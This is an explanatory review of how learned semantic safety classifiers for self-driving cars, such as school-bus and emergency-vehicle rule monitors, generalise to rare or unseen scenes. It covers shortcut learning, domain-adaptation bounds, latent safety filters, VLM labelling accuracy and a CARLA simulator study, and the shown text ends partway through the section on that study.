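# How well learned semantic safety classifiers generalise to rare and similar but unseen driving scenes

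## What a semantic safety classifier does and what counts as a new scene

A semantic safety classifier is a learned model that takes in images of a driving scene and labels the scene safe or unsafe according to a rule about what the scene means. Examples of such rules are stopping for a school bus whose stop arm is out, yielding to an ambulance, and following a temporary lane through roadworks. Self-driving cars already have good systems for avoiding collisions, but drivers have other duties too, and the classifier is meant to cover some of them. Because these scenes are uncommon, developers train the classifier on a few kinds and hope that it also handles similar ones. Experiments can test whether it does, but they can't give a clear answer until someone defines which scenes count as similar.

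### A collision check and a stopped bus

On 22 September 2025 a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right-hand side of a school bus, which had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice opening an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes what happened next. The car stopped, steered briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, then turned left across its nose and drove away past the extended arm while pupils were getting off on the other side. It hit nobody. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the car had kept "a safe distance from children" and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from its angle.

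A collision check uses the positions and speeds of the car, the bus and the pupils to predict the gaps between them over the next few seconds, and raises an alarm if any gap falls below a set distance. If the gaps were adequate, as Waymo says, a check running throughout would have raised no alarm. The car still broke the law, because every US state prohibits passing a school bus with its arm extended and red lights flashing. NHTSA's *School Bus Safety* tells drivers to wait until the lights stop, the arm folds back and the bus moves off.

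The rule against passing a stopped school bus exists to protect children who have not yet stepped into the road. *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey estimate of over 43.5 million illegal passes in the 2022–23 school year, and a federal count of 78 children killed as pedestrians going to or from a school bus in the ten years to 2021. Even if all of these deaths had followed an illegal pass, the figures would imply fewer than one death per five million passes. A model trained only on collisions would therefore have almost no evidence against passing a bus, so the label has to come from the rule.

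*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots in general. It defines physical safety as staying out of an unsafe subset of physical states, and semantic safety as respecting common-sense constraints that geometry alone does not easily reveal. Its examples are domestic, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater. For cars, physical safety is usually called geometric safety and concerns distances, speeds and lane boundaries. The paper places physical and semantic safety on a spectrum, where a judgement is more semantic the more it depends on context and the longer the delay between breaking the constraint and the harm. The school-bus rule is well towards the semantic end, because a driver need not stop for an empty bus parked in the same spot, even though all the distances are the same.

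Geometric filters, which correct a robot's controls to keep it inside a safe region, offer rigorous guarantees at run time. But *CRA* (2026), which reviews these filters, notes that they usually treat objects alike whatever risk each one poses. In robot navigation, *From Words to Safety* (2025) reports a very low rate of semantic compliance for a purely geometric filter, as one would expect of a system that receives no information about meaning. An engineer could draw a virtual wall across the road beside the bus for the geometric filter to enforce, but something would still have to recognise when the wall should be there.

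### The parts of a classifier

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier with the usual parts and tests it on three rules in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Four cameras around the car capture a set of images, called a frame, ten times a second. A neural network called an encoder compresses each frame into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state. Training determines what each number represents, and the compression may lose a distant stop arm that fills only a few pixels.

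The latent state belongs to a world model, a second network that updates the state from frame to frame and predicts how it will change if, for example, the car brakes or turns. The updates give the classifier some memory, which helps when a passing lorry hides the bus for a second. The predictions let it score future states as well. Cheng and colleagues run the world model 50 steps ahead, which is five seconds at their frame rate, and add up the scores, with an optional discount on later ones.

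The training labels come from a vision-language model (VLM), a large model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. The VLM is too slow to judge each frame as it arrives. Cheng and colleagues put typical inference times at upwards of 200 to 800 milliseconds per frame, and a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds. They therefore query the VLM only during training, on one frame in ten, and assume that its answer holds for the next nine. The small classifier learns to reproduce those answers from the latent state, so it also learns the VLM's interpretation of the rule, including any mistakes.

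The classifier outputs a margin score that is positive for safe, negative for unsafe, and further from zero the more clearly the latent state falls on one side of the boundary. A threshold turns the score into an alarm. With a single threshold at zero, a score fluctuating between +0.1 and −0.1 would switch the alarm on and off several times a second, so Cheng and colleagues use two thresholds. The alarm comes on when the score drops to the lower threshold and goes off only when the score climbs back to the upper one. A large margin doesn't guarantee a correct answer, especially for an unfamiliar scene, whose latent state can land far from the boundary on the wrong side.

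The word "unsafe" is ambiguous, which affects everything measured afterwards. When a car waits behind the bus with its brakes on, the rule applies and the car is obeying it. One developer might label that frame unsafe because the hazard is present, while another might label it safe because the car is behaving properly. Cheng and colleagues define the label as a violation, but they prompt the VLM to say whether the scene contains a risk. These two criteria usually give the same label while the car is moving, but different labels once it has stopped.

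### Rare, unseen and similar

A kind of scene is rare if it seldom turns up in ordinary driving, and unseen if it is missing from the training data, though people use the two words almost interchangeably. A stopped school bus is an everyday sight on American school mornings, but a dataset recorded at weekends may contain none. A developer can also stage a very rare scene a hundred times in a simulator and add it to the training data, so that it is no longer unseen even though it is still rare on the road.

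*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case, the field's term for a difficult, unusual scene, by the training data alone. A new observation with image x and label y is a corner case exactly when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data over images and labels. A scene therefore stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough examples of it. The paper's best argument for this is the traffic jam. An older scheme lists it as an anomaly, but the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving under limited conditions work only in traffic jams.

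"Similar" is the hardest of the three terms to define, because any two scenes are similar in some respect. Schmidt and colleagues separate a semantic corner case, where an unfamiliar object appears in part of an otherwise ordinary image, from a covariate one, where fog or darkness changes the whole image but its contents are familiar. An earlier scheme, summarised in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), has five levels (pixel, domain, object, scene, scenario) ordered by how hard each is to detect. Both schemes concern perception. For a classifier that judges a rule, the scale must also include whether the rule itself still holds, which suggests five steps.

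1. A new frame of a known scene type. The classifier has trained on buses stopped on a two-lane suburban street by day, and the test shows another such stop. If the test frame comes from the same clip as a training frame, a tenth of a second later, even this step is hardly a test.

2. A new layout, light or traffic. The same bus now stands on a four-lane road at dusk with a queue behind it, or the car approaches from a side street. US rules put the arm on the left of the bus, so a car arriving from the right, as in Atlanta, may see no arm at all.

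3. A new look of the decisive cue. eCFR's *Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*, the federal specification, requires a red octagon at least 450 millimetres across, and leaves room for variety within that. The arm may be reflective, or carry flashing lamps at top and bottom, or have the letters of STOP picked out in red lights. If a bus has two arms, the rear one must be blank on its forward side. A classifier that has latched on to white lettering beside a yellow bus has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training without being what the rule is about, and the blank side would expose it.

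4. A new object or situation that calls for the same rule. Children get off a hired coach with no stop arm, and a crossing guard holds up traffic with a hand-held sign. Whether this is the same rule depends on the wording. "Stop for a school bus whose arm is out" excludes the coach; "stay stopped while a signal protects children crossing" includes it.

5. A new rule. In a road-safety leaflet, the German state of Niedersachsen (Lower Saxony) tells drivers to pass a bus that has stopped with its hazard lights on at walking pace, and the instruction covers oncoming traffic too. The scene looks much like the American one and the right response is different. A classifier trained on American buses would flag a law-abiding German driver.

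The steps are ordered by how much the classifier must have learned the rule itself rather than the look of its training scenes. They are not strictly in order of difficulty, since thick fog at step 2 could well cause more errors than an unusual lamp at step 3.

The boundaries are also not always where a tester would put them. Wright and colleagues reviewed the school-bus laws of 54 US jurisdictions and found that many set different duties for different types of road. The laws differ mainly on whether drivers must stop for a bus on the far side of a divided highway. Traffic behind the bus must always stop, according to NHTSA's *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses*, but the duty of oncoming drivers varies by state, and so does the definition of a divided highway. A tester who adds a median strip to a simulated road as scenery may therefore move the test from step 2 to step 5 and make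 the old label wrong.

So "the classifier generalises to unseen scenes" could describe a major achievement or a trivial one. Robotics has the same problem. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) complain that each work on robot arms defines and measures its own type of generalisation. They sort the types into 22 axes according to whether a change affects the image, the instruction or the correct behaviour. They also prefer to change one thing at a time. Driving tests often change the street, light and vehicles all at once, so a drop in the score cannot be traced to any one of them. The number of training examples also needs to be stated. Cheng and colleagues describe their variants as "rarely seen" in one place and "unseen" in another, though the training set held ten clips of each.

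### Counting hits and misses

Four measures recur throughout the literature. An invented example of 1,000 frames, of which 100 are truly unsafe, is enough to define three of them.

| | Classifier flags as unsafe | Classifier passes as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe frames | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe frames | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all frames that the classifier labels correctly, which here is (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5%. Recall is the share of truly unsafe frames that it flags, which is 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe frames that it flags, which is 45 / 900 = 5%.

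Accuracy is the least informative of these when unsafe frames are scarce. A program that labelled every frame safe would have 90% accuracy here but a recall of zero, and Cheng and colleagues include such a program as a baseline. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 1,800 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of ordinary driving at ten frames a second.

Researchers sometimes measure recall over events instead of frames. An event counts as caught if the classifier flags at least one of its frames, so a single flagged frame in a ten-second event of 100 frames gives 100% event recall but 1% frame recall.

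The fourth measure, lead time, is the time from the classifier's first flag to the start of the hazard. If the first flag comes at 10.5 seconds and the stop arm starts to open at 12.0, the lead time is 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 21 metres. Lead time depends on when the annotator marked the hazard as starting. It also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall and the longest possible lead times.

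### Classifier, anomaly monitor, planner

Much of the research relevant to semantic classifiers tested other systems. The most similar are anomaly monitors, which report whether the current scene is unusual or likely to confuse the car. Many are trained only on normal driving and contain no rule. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) points out that common designs watch individual components, for instance by checking the object detector's confidence, but that some failures involve no faulty component. Tesla cars have reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In both cases the detector had correctly identified a traffic light or a stop sign. The paper calls these misleading combinations of familiar things semantic anomalies. Its own monitor turns the camera image into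 a list of objects and asks a language model whether anything on the list could mislead the car.

An anomaly monitor and a rule classifier can disagree and both be right. Elhafsi and colleagues placed odd objects, including an elephant, in the next lane of a simulated road. A monitor should flag the elephant, but a school-bus classifier should not. The opposite can happen on a weekday route where a bus stops at the same corner each morning. A monitor trained on that route has no anomaly to flag, but the classifier must still raise the alarm if the car fails to stop.

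A planner decides what the car does next. It may use a classifier's output, recognise the scene itself, or do neither. Recognition and decision can fail separately. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars already stopping for a school bus had started moving again because the software determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. A classifier might have scored perfectly on those scenes, but whether the cars stayed stopped would still have depended on how the planner used its output.

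This makes a planner's result on a new scene only indirect evidence about a classifier. When the planner fails, the cause may be recognition, the decision or the control of the car. It can also succeed for a reason unrelated to recognition. For example, if the car in front has stopped for the bus, a planner that only keeps its distance will stop too.

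## Theory and laboratory tests of why learning might transfer

A classifier trained only on yellow school buses can classify a white one correctly if something in its training makes it treat the two as alike. The encoder might do this by giving both buses similar latent states. The VLM that supplied the labels might also help, because its training covered far more of the world than the classifier's did. We can use theory to work out what each would have to achieve. Since 2025, robotics laboratories have tested parts of this argument, mostly on simulated robot arms and toy cars.

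### The case for transfer

Developers often start from a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. DINOv2, which several of the experiments below use, learned from 142 million images without human labels. Pretraining of this kind tends to give pictures with similar contents similar latent states. The classifier then draws its boundary through the latent space. If a white bus with its arm out lands among the yellow buses with their arms out, the classifier correctly labels it unsafe, even though the training set contained no white bus. A handful of examples could be enough, because pretraining has already grouped similar pictures and the examples only have to fix where the boundary runs.

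The VLM contributes differently, because its answer about a frame can reflect traffic law, news reports and many pictures of buses, none of which are in the classifier's training set. But the classifier receives only the answer, and only for the frames that the developer chose to label. A VLM might well answer that it is dangerous to pass a hired coach while children are getting off. If no labelled frame shows a coach, that judgement never reaches the classifier, and its output for a coach depends on which side of the decision boundary the encoder happens to place it. More VLM labels would help only if the new frames included a filmed or simulated coach.

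### Shortcuts and a two-feature example

The encoder may not group scenes the way the rule requires. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning, and that biological learners may share it. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, connect shortcut learning to the drop in networks' performance on data from a new setting. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn whichever features are easiest, so the same object can get a different label against a different background. Collecting more data doesn't help much if all of it shares the same bias. School buses are a good candidate for this problem, since the yellow paint covers much of the image, the arm covers very little, and the two nearly always appear together in American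 footage.

A latent state with two numbers, (m, c), is enough to show the mechanism. Let m = 1 when a vehicle has a stop arm out and 0 otherwise, and let c = 2 when the vehicle is yellow and 0 otherwise. In every scene the car is driving past the vehicle. The training set has one unsafe scene, a yellow bus with its arm out at (1, 2), and one safe scene, a white vehicle with no arm out at (0, 0).

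Many boundaries separate two points. A common choice is the widest-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from both. It passes through the midpoint, (0.5, 1), at right angles to the line that joins the points, so its equation is m + 2c = 2.5. The margin score is therefore 2.5 − m − 2c, which is positive on the safe side.

| Scene | (m, c) | Correct label | Score after two examples | Score after four examples |
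|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bus, arm out | (1, 2) | unsafe | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| White vehicle, no arm | (0, 0) | safe | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| White bus, arm out | (1, 0) | unsafe | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Yellow vehicle, no arm | (0, 2) | safe | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The classifier gets both training scenes right and both new ones wrong. It passes the white bus as safe with a score of +1.5, well above zero, and raises a false alarm at a yellow lorry. Colour dominates because yellow paint moves the latent state by 2, while the arm moves it by only 1. If yellow moved it by s instead, the white bus would score (s² − 1)/2, which is negative, and so correct, whenever s is below 1. The classifier would then learn the right rule from the same two examples. A pretrained encoder could help or hurt in this way, because it sets the relative size of each cue before the classifier sees any labels.

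Adding the other two scenes to the training set, the white bus as unsafe and the yellow lorry as safe, moves the widest-margin boundary to m = 0.5 and removes colour from the score. Either scene alone would have had the same effect, whereas a thousand more yellow buses with their arms out would have changed nothing. The correct boundary has a narrower margin than the wrong one (0.5 against about 1.12 in latent-space distance), so a wide margin on the training set is not evidence that the classifier has learned the rule.

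Real latent states have hundreds of numbers, and a new example rules out a shortcut only if it differs from the old examples on that cue. A white bus with its stop arm out and red lamps flashing rules out colour, but the classifier could still be relying on the lamps. Choosing good examples therefore requires some idea of which cue the classifier is using. For driving planners, paired simulator routes that change one thing at a time can reveal this, as a later section describes.

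### A bound on the error in a new setting

The two original training scenes fit two rules equally well, "do not pass a vehicle with its arm out" and "do not pass a yellow vehicle". The rules give opposite answers for both remaining scenes, so any classifier that is right about those scenes under one rule is wrong under the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. If two new settings produce identical training data but require different answers, no method that learns from the training data alone can guarantee low error in both.

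A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how the new setting relates to the old one. The best-known result of this kind is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It belongs to the theory of domain adaptation, which calls the training setting the source and the new setting the target. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies the bound to text, states it in the usual form. For every classifier h that the training method could produce,

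target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The source error is the share of mistakes on scenes like those in training. Developers can measure it directly.

The divergence, d, measures how much the two settings differ for classifiers of this kind. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that it is based on how much two classifiers disagree with each other in each setting. Any pair of classifiers that the method could produce will disagree on some share of source scenes and some share of target scenes. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs, is ½ d, which lies between 0 and 1. Calculating it requires only unlabelled images from both settings.

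The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier could achieve. It is small when one rule works in both settings. Suppose American and German images of a stopped bus were indistinguishable, but passing slowly was unsafe in one country and safe in the other. Every correct answer in one country would then be wrong in the other, and λ would be 1.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On target scenes, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement on target scenes is at most their disagreement on source scenes plus ½ d. On source scenes, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

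In the bus example, let the two original scenes be the source and the two extra scenes the target, with each scene equally common and any straight boundary allowed. The colour-based classifier has a source error of 0. The boundary m = 0.5 is right in all four scenes, so λ is also 0. These two classifiers agree on both source scenes and disagree on both target scenes, so ½ d is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%. This holds for both the colour-based classifier, which gets every target scene wrong, and the m = 0.5 classifier, which gets every target scene right.

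In practice, the bound rarely yields a usable number. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that when a classifier can easily tell source images from target images, the divergence is large and the bound is loose. Rendered streets are easy to tell from photographed ones, so a classifier trained only in simulation will usually get no useful guarantee for the road. A loose bound doesn't show that the classifier will fail there. Estimating the divergence also requires a sample of target images, which developers don't have for an unrecorded scene, and estimating λ requires target labels as well.

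One response is to train the encoder to make the two settings look the same, which pushes d towards zero. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that this also changes λ. In the bus example, an encoder that kept only the arm, m, would produce the latent states 0 and 1 in both settings, and one that kept only the colour, c, would produce 0 and 2 in both. Both encoders allow zero source error with zero divergence, but λ is 0 with the arm alone and 1 with colour alone, because the colours mean the opposite in the target scenes. The source labels and unlabelled target images give no basis for choosing between the two encoders. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that removing the divergence may not be enough.

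In a more cautious approach, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls testable learning, the method takes labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either produce a classifier with low error or reject the target sample. A car could respond to a rejection by slowing down or calling for help. But the method still needs a sample of the new scenes, and a rare scene may occur only once.

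### What the encoder keeps

Robotics researchers have studied the encoder's part in systems called latent safety filters. Like the geometric filters described earlier, they correct a robot's actions, but they work from the latent state instead of measured positions. Each contains a failure function h(z), which plays the part of the margin score and is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. Many designs combine it with a method from control theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, that computes a value

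V(z) = min { h(z), the largest V(next state) that any action can achieve }.

V is the lowest value the safety score h will reach from now on if the robot acts as safely as it can. When a toy car is heading for a wall too fast to stop, h is still positive because the car hasn't hit the wall, but V is already negative. The filter intervenes when the proposed action would lead to a low V.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latent states that lie close together are similarly dangerous. In this system, the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and a filter keeps the robot's latent state from becoming too similar to that of the image. For a simulated car, the filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states) of 75.5% when it used the raw latent states of a world model. This rose to 94.2% after the researchers trained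 a small extra network on pairs of images, using the car's true positions, so that similarity would reflect distance. On a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table, raw DINOv2 similarity failed to identify the region to avoid until the researchers added such a network, trained on 300 labelled trajectories.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the transfer argument. A general-purpose encoder groups images by overall content, and a school bus with its arm out has almost the same content as the same bus with its arm folded. Labels can correct the grouping, but the correction has to transfer too. Agrawal and colleagues don't test whether it does. They assume that the world model's training images include every constraint picture, and they leave unseen constraints as an open problem.

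An encoder can also lose the decisive cue entirely. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the effect of this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball towards a goal and a block sits at a random place. The encoders received the ball's position and speed as numbers, but the block appeared only in the camera images. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed.

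Mootz and colleagues call their measure overlap. They divided the latent states into 100 groups and the actions into nine, and called each combination a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell containing at least one hazard. If 40 of 100 safe actions share cells with hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell can stop every hazard only by refusing those 40 safe actions too. The researchers prove by counting that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter must refuse to stop every hazard.

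One study compared three encoders. For a direct test, it used 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the action was hazardous in one and safe in the other only because the block had moved.

| Encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
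| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels alone | 44–46% | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The block was plainly visible in the images, but it barely changed the latent state of the world model trained without safety labels. The distance between the latent states of a pair's two scenes was typically about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between those of unrelated scenes. A world model trained to predict its own next latent state can do so well while discarding information that matters for safety, and a classifier that takes only the latent state as input cannot recover that information. In the bus example, if the encoder keeps c and loses m, a white bus with its arm out and an ordinary white vehicle have the same latent state, so adding more labelled examples only gives that state contradictory labels.

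The last column of the table matters most for rare scenes. The researchers used hazards held back from training to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of all hazards. All three filters met this target, but one accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. A filter can therefore meet an error rate guaranteed over all hazards and still have a much higher rate for one uncommon kind.

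The overlap depends partly on how finely the latent space is divided. With 200 groups instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the world model trained without safety labels and to 37% for the separate encoder. The study covers only one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder was trained on labels for the same hazards that appear in the test. That encoder compresses each observation to 20 numbers, so it could easily discard a cue that wasn't needed to predict those labels, and recognising a new variant might depend on that cue. A general encoder probably keeps more of these cues but may give them the wrong weight.

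In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether general pretraining helps in practice. They compared five pretrained encoders in four simulated environments, either keeping the encoder's weights frozen or fine-tuning them during safety training. Filters built on frozen pretrained encoders did no better than filters built on encoders trained only on the task. Fine-tuning reduced violations for 16 of 18 filters, but on one task it also made most of them so cautious that the robot reached its goal less often.

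One of the environments was CARLA, where a failure meant that the car collided with the vehicle in front. The output of a classifier built on a compact DINOv2 encoding correlated with the true outcome at 0.238 when the encoder was frozen and at 0.600 after fine-tuning. Even a purely geometric failure was hard to detect from that encoding without further training. None of the tests used a new constraint, so they do not show whether fine-tuning preserves or erodes the broad grouping that transfer would depend on.

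A good classifier also did not ensure a good filter. In one task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. The fine-tuned encoder whose classifier had the highest correlation with the truth (0.620) gave a filter with 5.30 violations per episode, slightly more than the 4.98 with no filter. The encoder with the lowest correlation (0.449) gave the best filter, with 0.42 violations per episode. Filter results, like planner results, are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers.

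### Unseen constraints on a tabletop

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) provide the most direct test of transfer in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They trained one filter to obey constraints written in plain English, such as "avoid the milk box", and then tested it with constraints naming objects absent from its training. The filter's encoder came from π0.5, a general robot-control model that combines camera images, the text of the constraint and the position of the arm. The paper acknowledges that π0.5's training had probably covered these objects, so they were new only to the filter, as the argument for transfer assumes.

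All the tasks ran in a simulator. In Safe Grab an arm moved a block to a goal, and in Safe Wipe it wiped dirt off a table, both while avoiding named objects. In Stack Blocks it stacked coloured blocks in a prescribed order. The training labels came from the simulator's exact distances, without a VLM. For the avoidance tasks, the researchers put two objects in each scene, named only one, and steered the arm towards each in turn. A good filter should block contact with the named object and allow contact with the other.

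| Test | Measure | Familiar | New objects or colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | Touched the named object | 26% | 52% |
| Safe Grab | Touched the unnamed object | 74% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe | Touched the named object | 38% | 56% |
| Safe Wipe | Touched the unnamed object | 56% | 70% |
| Stack Blocks, three blocks | Picked up blocks in the right order | 80% | 82% |
| Stack Blocks, four blocks | Picked up blocks in the right order | 64% | 44% |

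The paper describes the transfer as partial, which may overstate it for Safe Grab. With familiar objects, the arm touched the unnamed object 48 percentage points more often than the named one, so the filter clearly distinguished them. With new objects, the gap was 8 points. If each variation used 50 scenes, as the main experiments did, 8 points is only four scenes, which could easily be chance. In Safe Wipe, the gap shrank less, from 18 points to 14, but the filter intervened less overall and the arm hit the forbidden object more often than not.

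The result for three blocks looks much better, since changing two of the colours made no difference. When the researchers also replaced cubes with cylinders, the score fell to 72%. It was 64% when the instruction wrongly used "cube" for a cylinder, and 62% when the two objects had the same colour and only shape distinguished the target. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter uses both colour and shape.

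The 82% isn't a reliable measure of transfer to new colours, because the filter could have got the order right without using colour. One of the three blocks is the base of the stack, and the researchers always placed the blocks so that the nearer of the other two was the wrong one to pick up first. A filter that steered the arm to the farther block would therefore succeed. With four blocks, ruling out the nearest still leaves two candidates, and new colours cut the score by 20 points. The lower scores for new shapes suggest that appearance did play some part.

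On the scale of new scenes set out earlier, new colours give the decisive cue a new look, and new objects present a new situation under the same rule. Every test used the constraint types from training, "avoid" and "grasp". Tabbara and colleagues say that transfer to other types is still an unsolved problem.

### VLMs as labellers

In the same paper, Tabbara and colleagues explain that they took their labels from the simulator because of an earlier test of eleven VLMs. They showed the VLMs 500 images of a robot arm at work, half of them showing a failure. In each prompt, they named the objects to avoid and asked whether the robot had touched, moved or toppled one of them.

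| VLM | Recall (failures caught) | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% | 72.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |

The most accurate model missed more than four failures in ten. Five of the eleven models caught fewer than one in ten and answered "not a failure" almost every time. Showing ten consecutive frames instead of one didn't help, as Gemini then caught only 37.6% of the failures. Many of the errors seem to come from poor basic perception. When the researchers asked which object was closest to the gripper, Gemini was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time.

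How much this harms a classifier trained on the VLM's answers depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. If the VLM missed 44% of failures at random, most examples resembling a typical failure would still be labelled "unsafe", and a classifier trained on enough of them could end up more accurate than the VLM. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the VLM always misses contact that the arm hides from the camera, every label for that situation is wrong and the classifier learns the error. Mistakes in perception are likely to be systematic, because the same viewpoint hides the same things each time. Road scenes may be easier for a VLM than a gripper seen at an awkward angle, but developers would have to measure the VLM's accuracy on each rule before relying on its labels.

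### Confident errors in a new setting

One common way to detect new scenes that a system can't handle is to train several copies of the part that predicts the next latent state and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that the copies can agree on a wrong prediction. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was about the same inside the zone as outside it, and a filter that relied on it did not stop the car from colliding.

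Their own filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next image, and becomes more cautious as the difference grows. They tested it in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the system about two-thirds of a second late, the best rival filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs did.

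This check detects motion that the world model didn't predict. It would probably not help with the white school bus, which slows down, stops and moves off just as a yellow one does. The world model could predict all of this motion accurately even if the classifier mislabelled the bus.

### From tables to roads

Laboratory tasks are good at showing that a mechanism exists. Mootz and colleagues could move one block without changing anything else, which is nearly impossible on a street, and the simulator provided the correct label for every action. Their finding that an encoder can discard information about an obstacle visible in its images doesn't depend on the obstacle being a block in a maze. Labels were also needed to make similarity reflect danger on both a simulated car and a real robot arm, so this need is probably not specific to one set-up.

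The percentages may not carry over to driving. The tabletop cameras are fixed or mounted on the wrist, and the obstacles are a few large objects within arm's reach, whereas a stop arm first appears as a few pixels at a distance. Of the 5,000 robot trajectories that Tabbara and colleagues collected for the VLM tests, 88.6% contained a violation. Violations are rare on the road, so false alarms matter much more there.

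The biggest difference is in the rules. In the avoidance tasks, the language only identifies an object, and the constraint is then a minimum distance from it. The school-bus rule can't be reduced to a distance. None of these robot experiments trained a classifier on such a rule and then changed the scene. The simulator experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which uses three driving rules, comes closer to doing this.

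## A driving-simulator experiment that trains on three rules and tests on variants

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University published LSRE (Latent Semantic Rule Encoding), the classifier used as the example in the opening section. They trained it in the CARLA simulator on scenes with emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses, then tested it on a variant of each. LSRE only raises an alarm and leaves the driving to other software, so its scores measure the classifier's performance without a planner's influence.

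LSRE labelled 89.51% of frames correctly on familiar scenes and 81.25% on the variants. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it "generalizes to rarely seen semantic-similar test cases". The significance of the eight-point drop depends on how much of the variants the classifier had already seen and how hard the variant clips were for any system.

### From the VLM's answers to a margin score

Each clip in the experiment lasts ten seconds, or 100 frames. The VLM judges only one frame in ten, so a clip needs ten queries, but labels go out of date whenever the scene changes between queries. If a school bus opens its stop arm just after the VLM has judged a frame, up to nine frames keep the label "safe". If the change is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, an average of 4.5 frames are wrong, or 4.5% of a clip with one change. These errors all come just after a change, when a monitor's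 timing matters most.

The classifier reads the latent state of a recurrent world model, which means that each state depends on the one before. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, which proposed the latent safety filters of the last section, describe the two operations that such a model alternates between:

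prediction: ẑ(t+1) = transition model applied to z(t) and the robot's action

correction: z(t+1) = encoder applied to ẑ(t+1) and the new observation

While the car is driving, new camera images correct each prediction a tenth of a second later. When LSRE looks ahead, it has no new images, so the transition model builds on its own predictions and its errors accumulate. Nakamura and colleagues stopped after 25 steps when they trained a filter for a simulated car, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data, whereas LSRE continues for 50. Its forecasts are probably less reliable for a variant than for a familiar scene, since the world model has had less training on it.

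A small network then turns the latent state z into the margin score h(z). Cheng and colleagues train it with a hinge loss, a standard penalty that for a frame with label y has the form

loss = max(0, δ − y × h(z)).

The positive number δ sets how far from zero the score must be for the loss to be zero. A safe frame (y = +1) must score at least δ, and an unsafe frame (y = −1) must score −δ or lower. If δ is 1 and a frame scores +0.3, the loss is 0.7 if the frame is safe and 1.3 if it is unsafe. Training raises the score in the first case and lowers it in the second.

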